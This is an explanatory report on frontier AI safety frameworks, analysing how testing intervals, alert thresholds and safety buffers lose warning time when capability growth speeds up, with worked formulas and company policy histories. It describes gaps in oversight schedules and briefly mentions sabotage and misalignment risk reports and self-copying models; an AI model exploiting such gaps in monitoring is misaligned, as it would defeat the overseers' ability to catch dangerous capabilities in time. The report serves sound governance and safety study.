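# How frontier safety frameworks lose warning time when capability trends bend

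## What safety frameworks measure and when they act

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for testing its most capable models and tying safeguards to the results. The company specifies in advance a level of dangerous capability that would call for stronger safeguards. It tests its models at intervals and promises to have those safeguards ready before any model reaches that level.

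Suppose a company tests a model in training every three months and requires stronger safeguards once it scores 80 points. On January 1 the model scores 60. It has been gaining 5 points a month, so the company expects a score of 75 in April and schedules the safeguards for May 1, when the model should reach 80. But progress doubles to 10 points a month. The model reaches 80 on March 1, between tests, and scores 90 on April 1. By then the safeguards are a month overdue and still a month from ready. This happened because the company assumed progress would continue at the same pace, even though it ran every test and heeded every result.

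### Where the idea came from

Such a policy is built on rules of the form "if a model can do X, then we do Y". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed much of this approach with ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. Anthropic (2023), the maker of Claude, put the first such policy into effect on September 19, 2023, and credited both. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) publicly argued that other developers should adopt such policies. In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) asked the major companies for "if-then commitments", which are specific measures that each company would take if it found specific red-line capabilities in its systems.

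OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that rest partly on these frameworks.

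METR wanted the conditional form to appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry. The first group could expect the conditions to be met soon, and the second could expect the policy to require little beyond some testing. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024, recommended the same design to governments, with requirements that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if it slows.

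A company can adopt an if-then commitment without forecasting anything, but keeping it is harder because the promised measures take time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, warned in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that addressing weapons and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time before a model's release. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged that some of its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, described a company that estimates the dangerous ability is N years off and staffs its safety teams to be ready by then. That estimate depends on how fast the company expects AI to progress.

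Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or deployment whenever its safeguards fell behind, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. But a pause helps only if the company knows how capable its model is, and in the January case nobody knows until April. Anthropic has also loosened its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer commits to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections could set the pace. A company that is less willing to pause has a greater need for early warning.

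### What the thresholds cover

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Most developers chose this kind of threshold as a compromise between two alternatives, which the Frontier Model Forum describes. A limit on training computation is easy to check, but a small, efficient model can be dangerous and still fall below it. A limit on risk itself, such as the aviation industry's permitted odds of catastrophic failure per flight hour, would be the most direct, but AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate such odds.

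METR found that the published policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Many also cover chemical weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI has a similar threshold and measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so that the baseline does not rise with each new chatbot. The concern with cyberattack is that a model could automate or strengthen attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure. Some companies add other dangers, such as models that copy themselves across servers and models that manipulate people on a large scale.

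Automated AI research differs from the other thresholds because crossing it could shorten the warning time for all the others. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically for reasons connected with automation. A model that can do AI research might make the next model arrive sooner, whereas the ability to help build a weapon would not. Anthropic says every other threat on its list could then develop very quickly.

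### Tests, alerts and buffers

These thresholds are descriptions in words, so someone has to turn them into tests. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a dangerous thing, or something close to it. Karnofsky starts with an experiment that would settle whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. Determined novices with some equipment, a modest budget and the model would try to make one, and researchers would compare their results with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, but researchers can run a harmless imitation using laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, though it is slow and expensive. When he wrote, most evaluations were much simpler, often just questions about chemistry and biology.

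The simple tests work because they are easier than the real task. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work, so a low score gives some reassurance. A high score leads to further investigation, because a model that answers correctly may still be unable to give that guidance. A low score is less reassuring if the testers did not get the model's best work out of it. In Anthropic's 2024 tests, Claude 3 Opus beat its predecessor on one new biology test, while staying under the trigger, but did worse on others. Anthropic took the worse results as a hint that its testers had not drawn out everything the model could do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that decisions based on them need large safety margins.

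A company sets an alert threshold, a lower test score that a model should reach before the capability threshold. The safety buffer is the distance in capability between the two. Anthropic had a buffer in 2023 because models come in discrete sizes, serious testing takes a long time, and a company that means to stop just short of a threshold can easily overshoot.

If the alert in the January case is set at 65 points, the buffer is 15 points. At the old pace, the April score of 75 triggers the alert a month before the model reaches 80. That month is the warning time, the time between the test that reveals an alert and the crossing of the capability threshold. The company needs the warning time to be at least as long as its response time, the time it takes to put the safeguards in place after it sees the alert. At the doubled pace, the model passes both 65 and 80 within a single evaluation interval,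 the time between one round of tests and the next, so the company gets no warning.

A wider buffer would have helped, but a company that sets its alert threshold very low will keep investigating, or restricting, models that pose no danger. METR worried from the start about evaluations that "constantly sound false alarms".

Companies can measure buffers and intervals in effective compute instead of months or test points, as Anthropic's first policy did. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer triples its computation and also finds algorithms that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that each year spending on the largest training runs was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient.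 Together, those rates multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year. One advantage of this unit is that the next test falls due sooner when training speeds up.

### Two yardsticks for progress

A single test makes a poor long-run record, because models sooner or later reach its ceiling. Two measures have lasted longer.

The first measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Time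 Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes.

The five-hour figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works unattended. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. The model also can't necessarily do everything a person could do in five hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The measure is also weak for long tasks. METR's 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

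The second yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all together so that

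expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the model should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

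Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero is therefore arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent better. The meaningful measures are the gaps between scores and how quickly the best score rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the index, proposes using the index to detect rapid accelerations, including the kind that automated AI research might cause.

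### How to read a doubling time

Time horizons have grown by multiplication, which makes them hard to read on an ordinary chart. A quantity that doubles at a perfectly steady rate looks flat for years and then seems to shoot upward, though nothing about its growth has changed. A logarithmic chart removes the illusion. Equal distances up its axis stand for equal multiplications, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight to sixteen. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days

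H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d.

The second expression describes a straight line with slope 1/d. A straight line on the chart means a constant doubling time. A bend is a lasting change in the slope.

METR's 2026 estimates give three doubling times, depending on how far back the fit begins. The other columns follow by arithmetic.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 1 hour to 8 |
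|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 13 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 9 months |

The yearly column is the misleading one. Halving the doubling time from 196 days to 98 makes the line twice as steep, so the speed-up factor, which compares slopes, is 2. But growth over a year rises from 3.6 times to about 13 times. In Anthropic's similar example for effective compute, doubling a normal pace of ninefold growth a year gives 81-fold growth, because two years' progress fits into one.

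A doubling time also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, on a largely overlapping set of models. The ECI doesn't need a logarithmic axis, because each added point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Steady progress on the index means gaining the same number of points each year, as on the imaginary scale in the January case.

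### Why compare AI progress with recessions

AI has only a few years of such measurements, too few to show much about how well anyone spots a change of trend. In economics, many forecasters in many countries have published dated predictions of growth for decades. Economists later settle on the turning point, the date when an economy passed from growth to recession or back, so researchers can check who saw the change coming and how long the others took to notice. Forecasters face much the same difficulty as safety teams, because extending the recent trend works in most years but fails when the trend changes, which is when accuracy matters most. The comparison is imperfect because a recession reverses a trend, whereas a bend in AI progress may only make it steeper, and because economists have been through enough recessions to practise on.

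## The testing intervals and buffers companies have set

The January case used invented numbers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave actual figures in their first frameworks for how much a model could grow before the next round of tests. All three have since dropped or loosened those figures.

| Framework | When the company tests or reports | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold effective compute |
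| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tests at every twofold rise in effective compute, and after a major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Aims to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute, and after every three months of fine-tuning | No figure |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | No figure |
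| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tests on listed occasions, such as the release of a frontier model | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Risk assessment at first release, and again after a material gain in capability | Adjustable, no figure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses of markedly more capable models | No figure |

### How the first rules worked

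Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test a model whenever effective compute had risen fourfold since the last round of tests, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Anthropic included the three-month rule because a model can keep improving after its main training ends, as developers fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and give it better tools and instructions. Developers call these gains post-training enhancements, and a count of training computation may miss most of them. At the tenfold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues reported, effective compute takes about seven months to rise fourfold, so tests would normally have come due under the three-month rule first.

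The buffer was sixfold, also in effective compute. Suppose a model falls just short of the alert threshold in one round of tests. By the next round, its effective compute has risen fourfold, so it is well past the alert threshold but needs a further 1.5-fold rise to reach the capability threshold (4 × 1.5 = 6). If Anthropic had tested at every sixfold rise and kept a fourfold buffer, a model could have passed both thresholds between tests, as the model in the January case did.

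Google DeepMind's first framework had the sixfold interval. It would have needed a ninefold buffer to leave the same margin as Anthropic, but the company promised only an adequate buffer and gave no number. OpenAI set the shortest interval of the three, a twofold rise, and also gave no numerical buffer. It did commit to forecasting how the risks would develop, to give itself lead time for safety and security measures.

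### The argument the rules share

These rules protect anyone only if several things are true at once. Set out as premises, they are:

1. The company can measure how close a model is to a capability threshold.
2. Progress over the next interval will resemble progress over the last one.
3. The safety buffer is larger than the progress a model makes in one interval.
4. The company can put the safeguards in place in the warning time that remains.

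If all four hold, a test reveals the alert before the model becomes dangerous, and the safeguards are ready when it does.

Every alert threshold depends on measurement. A testing interval set in calendar time also depends on steady progress, since a three-month interval stays equally safe only if capabilities advance about as much in three months as they used to. An interval set in effective compute adjusts to faster training, but it still depends on each fourfold increase adding about as much capability as the last.

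Anthropic's sixfold buffer was meant to be larger than one testing interval. This held only for the compute rule, because a buffer in effective compute can't be directly compared with an interval in months. For safeguard readiness, Anthropic relied on its promise to pause, which still appeared at the start of its policy in May 2025.

### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published a new version of its policy and a review of how well it had kept to the old one. It reported four lapses and judged that each posed minimal risk.

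In one lapse, Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval had run out. It said the extra days let its teams get better work out of the model, which improved the tests. A three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic responded with a much larger change, doubling the interval to six months.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because, according to the changelog in its current policy, it had found that testing every three months forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. That is a fair argument, since a rushed test tends to understate what a model can do, and an understated score delays an alert just as a missed test would. For example, the review showed that some of the tests had left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though Anthropic thought this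 was unlikely to have hidden much. The longer interval allows better measurement, but it also relies more on the assumption that progress will continue at the same pace.

Another lapse came from vague wording in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy specified for testing autonomy, and under one reading it should have amended the policy first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better measure of the same thing, whether a model can do work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

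The lapse most relevant to warning time was that, in one domain it did not name, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. To establish it, testers would have to show that a model with a given score today would still fall short of the dangerous level after a sixfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic said its techniques could not yet make such forecasts with confidence. It had used observation and rough predictions instead.

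Anthropic considered it safe enough to go without a measured buffer because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, meaning that similar increases in computation brought similar gains. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. This may well be an accurate description of 2024, but it is an odd reason not to measure the buffer, since a buffer is most useful when progress is irregular.

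The new policy removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer it should require. Testers would instead match the effort expected of a likely adversary and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. It would instead make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from a threshold, with the required distance left to judgement. Outsiders could still work out when the next assessment was due, but they could no longer check whether the buffer was larger than the interval.

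The same revision did add something that works like an alert. Anthropic had planned to raise its safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. It decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its preparation of the stronger safeguards.

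In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another promise about timing. Its first policy had grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise because dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in groups, and committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The reasoning is sensible, but the old rule had guaranteed that the tests for a level would exist before models reached it.

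Anthropic's later statements suggest that the assumptions of 2024 have become harder to rely on. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which it then defined as doing all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had therefore begun writing sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The main advantage of this policy is that it does not require a precise measurement.

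Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It lists sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale as a possibility that limits the assessment. This does not contradict the 2024 review, which was about test buffers and covered only the situation at the time. But a company that takes sudden change seriously has more use for a measured buffer than it had in 2024.

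### Tests that wait for a jump

A company can also test when something has changed rather than at fixed intervals. Most frameworks now lean toward this approach or don't commit to either.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Overall scores were low, from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

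To get full marks on the evaluation frequency criterion, a company had to test both at fixed time intervals and at fixed steps in effective compute, and justify the interval it chose. Anthropic scored 100 percent. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Elsewhere in the study, Stelling and colleagues credit Microsoft with promising to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to catch post-training enhancements, and G42 with promising to circulate internal reports on its capability tests at least as often.

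These scores measure what companies have written down. A company with a poor score may still test its models every week, as noted in the study's discussion of its limits. But for most of these companies, outsiders can't tell when the next test is due or whether it is late.

Google DeepMind scored 10 percent, although its framework has the clause that deals most directly with a change in the pace of progress. The company sets alert thresholds to show when a model might reach a capability threshold before the next risk assessment, which amounts to requiring that the buffer be larger than one testing interval. DeepMind says it may test more often or move the alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". Anthropic and OpenAI also track the pace of progress, but mainly as a possible capability threshold in its own right.

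The clause is better than assuming that the next interval will resemble the last, but it is entirely discretionary. Stelling and colleagues complain that DeepMind describes neither the size of the buffer nor how it decides how often to test. DeepMind would also have to recognise a speed-up before the buffer ran out.

DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Stelling and colleagues object mainly to this trigger for repeat assessments. They would prefer testing at a regular pace that doesn't depend on noticing a jump, because by the time the company notices one, it may be too large for the company's safeguards to catch up.

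DeepMind partly addresses this by looking for such jumps with automated benchmarks, which it may run whenever it finishes a stage of training. Testers can then use the results to decide whether the more demanding test is necessary. This is a reasonable use of their time, and in the January case a benchmark run in February would have shown the model at 70 points instead of the expected 65. A fixed schedule cannot prevent a jump between tests either, but it limits how long the jump can go unseen. DeepMind has set no such limit, because it says only that it "may" run its benchmarks.

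The same objection applies to OpenAI's 2025 framework, which replaced the twofold rule with a list of occasions for testing. The list includes every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and important changes in how people can use an existing model. It also includes smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, but OpenAI has to notice those gains before the rule applies. OpenAI has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical, so reaching High gives some warning of Critical. For High itself, the company says it wants tests that accurately show whether a system "has reached" the threshold, and such a test may give no warning time even if it is very precise.

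There is still a case for event triggers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers when outside evaluators should review how a developer handles risk. A fixed schedule leaves less to the developer's discretion and makes results comparable over time. However, it may miss the moment when a review is most needed, and a developer that knows the date can curate documents or influence how staff behave beforehand. Evaluators could instead respond to events such as a major gain in capability, a model's access to new tools or the failure of a safety control. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on it to report them promptly, and some come to light only after harm has occurred. Evaluators can combine the two approaches, according to the paper. Anthropic's 2023 rule did something similar for internal tests, with one trigger for growth in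 computation and another for elapsed time.

### From testing dates to reporting dates

Anthropic received full marks for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, about two months after the study appeared. The new policy has neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule for tests. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what the models can do, what safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why the company thinks continuing is justified.

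The first version of this rule required a report to cover all models publicly deployed at publication, along with internal models that posed significant additional risks. Since July 2026, version 3.4 has let Anthropic choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, because the company found it hard to keep reports thorough while adding very recent developments at short notice. This can delay coverage. If Anthropic begins using a model just after a coverage date set 30 days before one report, and publishes the next report six months after that one, the model first appears in a Risk Report about seven months into its use.

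Off-cycle analyses are meant to shorten that wait for the models that matter most. Anthropic publishes one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. For an internal model, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed. The internal rule covers misalignment and automated research but not chemical and biological weapons, presumably because an unreleased model is of little use to an outside attacker.

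The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model finishes training or when staff begin to use it. The objection to waiting for a jump therefore applies here too, although the regular Risk Report provides a backstop that DeepMind's rule lacks. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

Anthropic may still test as often as it did before. Each Risk Report has to include capability evaluations for every model it covers, and the company may run many more. But a reporting date mainly protects outsiders by limiting how long they go without news, whereas the older rule limited how far a model could advance before the company had to test it.

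GovAI considers the reports a real improvement in openness, especially about internal models, but points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### Whether the safeguards can be ready

The 2026 rewrite also removed the promise to pause if safeguards were not ready in time. GovAI reports that one of Anthropic's reasons was that the promise gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have obliged it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to stop. If so, the promise was weakening the measurements used to decide when a pause was needed.

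For some safeguards, a few more months of warning would not have been enough. Anthropic's stronger security standard, which would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says no one can currently reach the level above it. When a company does not know how to build a safeguard, its response time has no upper limit, so no testing interval can guarantee enough warning.

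In a smaller episode in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a safeguard that it did know how to build. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which required the stronger protections of AI Safety Level 3, it changed the security part of that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Stelling and colleagues count this as a weakening without justification, but the changelog does give one. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. Even if Anthropic was right, its changing a standard a week before it applied is poor evidence that companies can finish their safeguards on schedule.

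### Reporting dates in law

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Signatories choose when to run lighter tests during development, and may set these points by time, training computation or stage of work. They must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They must also update a report when they have reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds.

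The code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They must explain their assumptions in writing, including any expectation that the next year will resemble the last. Few voluntary frameworks have a comparable requirement.

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. These summaries are due quarterly by default, but a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

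The California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid exact numbers. A company that finishes its tests three days late has clearly broken a promise to test every three months, but not a promise to test "as appropriate." Anthropic has partly avoided this problem by publishing a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. The European code calls for safety margins but does not set their size, and neither it nor the California law sets a maximum interval between capability tests.

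## How much warning a speed-up removes

The company in the January case had no guaranteed warning even at the old pace. At 5 points a month, its 15-point safety buffer would last three months, the same as its evaluation interval. The company expected a month's warning only because the model was due to pass the alert threshold on February 1, two months before the April test. If the model had passed 65 points on January 2, the day after a test, it would have reached 80 one day after the next test, leaving the company one day's warning.

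For reliable warning, the buffer has to cover both the evaluation interval (Δ), because the model can be past the alert threshold for that long before a test shows it, and the response time (L). If safeguards take six months to put in place and tests run every three months, the buffer has to last nine months. At 5 points a month that is 45 points, so the alert threshold should be 35. If the model passes 35 just after a test, the next test will show this three months later, and the company will still have the six months it needs.

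### The warning-time formula

Suppose progress doubles to 10 points a month just as the model reaches 35. The model then gains the 45 points in 4.5 months. The alert can still go unseen for three of those months because the test dates haven't changed, which leaves the company a month and a half for work that takes six months.

The same steps work for any numbers. The speed-up factor (k) is the new rate of progress divided by the old one, a ratio that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, also use to define a speed-up. The buffer lasts Δ + L at the old pace and (Δ + L)/k at the new one. Subtracting the longest time an alert can go unseen gives the worst-case warning time:

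W = (Δ + L)/k − Δ.

At the old pace k is 1, so W equals L and the company has exactly the time it needs. A speed-up removes

L − W = (Δ + L)(1 − 1/k),

and the warning reaches zero when

k = 1 + L/Δ.

With a response time of six months, the worst-case warning in months is:

| Speed-up factor | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
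| 3 | 0 | −2 |

These figures are illustrative, and the six months is not any company's estimate. The −2 means that the model can cross the capability threshold two months before a test triggers the alert. Anthropic's first policy covered this situation. If a model in training had already passed the next level, the company would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and convene senior staff to decide whether to delete them.

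A speed-up makes the safeguards late well before it removes all the warning. In the best case, a test happens just as the model passes the alert threshold, and the company gets the whole shortened buffer, (Δ + L)/k, as warning. This is still shorter than the response time, L, once k exceeds 1 + Δ/L. With tests every three months, this happens once the speed-up exceeds just 1.5.

Much of the value of a promise to pause at an alert is that the company can tolerate a larger speed-up. It only has to see the alert before the model crosses the capability threshold, which it can do at any speed-up below 3x if it tests every three months. A company that keeps training needs the full six months of warning, and in the worst case any speed-up leaves it with less.

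The six-month column assumes a buffer of twelve months instead of nine. A company that lengthened its testing interval from three months to six but kept the nine-month buffer would have only three months of worst-case warning at the old pace, and none at a speed-up of 1.5. Shortening the interval helps, but even with continuous testing, the worst-case warning would be L/k, or three months at a doubled pace.

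Maintenance engineers face the same problem with machine parts that show signs of wear before they fail. They call the time between the first detectable sign and the failure the P-F interval. Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval* describes the worst case, in which an inspector checks a bearing just before it reaches the alarm level and returns just before it seizes. According to Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, engineers usually inspect at half the P-F interval, but only if that interval is "reasonably consistent". When AI progress bends, the interval is no longer consistent, because the buffer stays the same size but lasts for a different length of time.

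### The chance of no warning

The worst case also takes bad luck, since the model has to pass the alert threshold just after a test. If it is equally likely to do so at any point in the interval, the chance that it crosses both thresholds before the next test is

1 − (Δ + L)/(kΔ)

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. With tests every six months and progress at three times the old pace, the buffer lasts four months. A model that passes the alert threshold in the first two months of an interval will therefore cross the capability threshold before the next test, which gives a chance of one in three. With tests every three months the chance is still zero at that pace, but it rises to one in four when progress is four times as fast.

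In cancer screening, the corresponding failure is called an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. *Methodological issues for determining intervals of subsequent cancer screening* (Bae, 2014) explains how researchers choose the interval between screenings from the sojourn time, the period in which a test could detect a cancer that has not yet caused symptoms. Small liver cancers, for example, take about five months to grow from one to three centimetres, and South Korea's program screens high-risk people every six months, a choice that also reflects cost. Screening researchers can average the sojourn time over many patients, but an AI company has far fewer cases to average, and its next model may not develop like the last.

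In maintenance research, the equivalent is the delay-time model. Christer proposed it in 1982, and *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) extends it. A machine develops a hidden defect and fails some time later, so an inspection helps only if it happens after the defect appears and before the machine fails. Most researchers have had to solve such models numerically or by approximation. The expression above is simple because it assumes perfect tests and a buffer that always lasts the same time at a given pace.

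### Other ways progress can speed up

The formula assumes that the bend comes at the alert threshold. If it comes earlier, the worst-case warning is the same, but the company has longer to notice the change. If it comes later, the speed-up shortens only the rest of the buffer. Suppose the company tests every three months and the pace doubles halfway through the nine-month buffer. The first half lasts 4.5 months and the second lasts 2.25. Subtracting the three months between tests leaves a worst-case warning of 3.75 months, which is a loss of 2.25 months, compared with 4.5 if the pace had doubled at the threshold.

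A jump is a sudden gain after which progress returns to its old pace. It also uses up the buffer, though it isn't a bend. If a model inside the buffer gains four months' worth of progress overnight, the company loses four months of warning, however often it tests. A jump larger than the buffer can carry a model past both thresholds at once, so no test can fall between them.

One possible cause of a speed-up is a better way of using an existing model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools that surround it. It exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Such an improvement could raise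 the ability that triggers the alert and the dangerous ability at the same time.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe two ways an early-warning test can fail. First, the time between the warning sign and the danger may be shorter than the evaluation interval, which is the case the formula describes. Second, the dangerous ability may appear without the expected warning sign. No buffer protects against this second failure, because the alert threshold and the capability threshold are then not on the same scale.

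Progress may also accelerate gradually. Suppose the pace is at its old level when the model reaches the alert threshold, and from then on it doubles smoothly every D months. The buffer then lasts

(D / ln 2) × ln(1 + (Δ + L) × ln 2 / D).

If the pace doubles every year, the nine-month buffer lasts about 7.2 months. With tests every three months, the worst-case warning is 4.2 months, far longer than after a sudden doubling. But a buffer of the same size for another capability threshold, entered a year later, would last only four months and leave one month of warning. It would be hard to tell from the first alert how short the second warning would be.

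Any delay in reporting a test result shortens the warning time by the same amount. The formula assumes that the people who must act learn of an alert on the day of the test, but serious tests can take a long time. Anthropic sized its 2023 buffer partly so that training could safely continue while tests ran. If tests happen every three months and the pace of progress doubles, a one-month delay cuts the warning from 1.5 months to half a month.

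People outside the company find out later. Suppose a regulator relied only on Anthropic's Risk Reports, which may be six months apart and 30 days out of date when they appear. If the buffer lasted twelve months at the old pace, the regulator would have about five months' warning in the worst case. If the pace doubled, the buffer would last only six months, and the report could appear about a month after the model had crossed the capability threshold.

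### Tests set by computation instead of the calendar

The calculations so far assume tests on fixed dates. If a company instead tests at set rises in effective compute, the interval shrinks from Δ to Δ/k along with the buffer, and the worst-case warning becomes

W = (Δ + L)/k − Δ/k = L/k.

With a response time of six months, a compute rule would leave three months of warning if the pace of progress doubled. Calendar tests would leave 1.5 months or none, depending on the interval between tests. As the pace rises further, the warning under a compute rule keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

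Anthropic's 2023 rule combined a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, which left a factor of 1.5 in the worst case. How long that lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. At ninefold growth a year, the normal pace in Anthropic's own illustration, a 1.5-fold rise takes

12 × ln 1.5 / ln 9 ≈ 2.2 months.

At 81-fold growth, which is double that pace, it takes 1.1 months.

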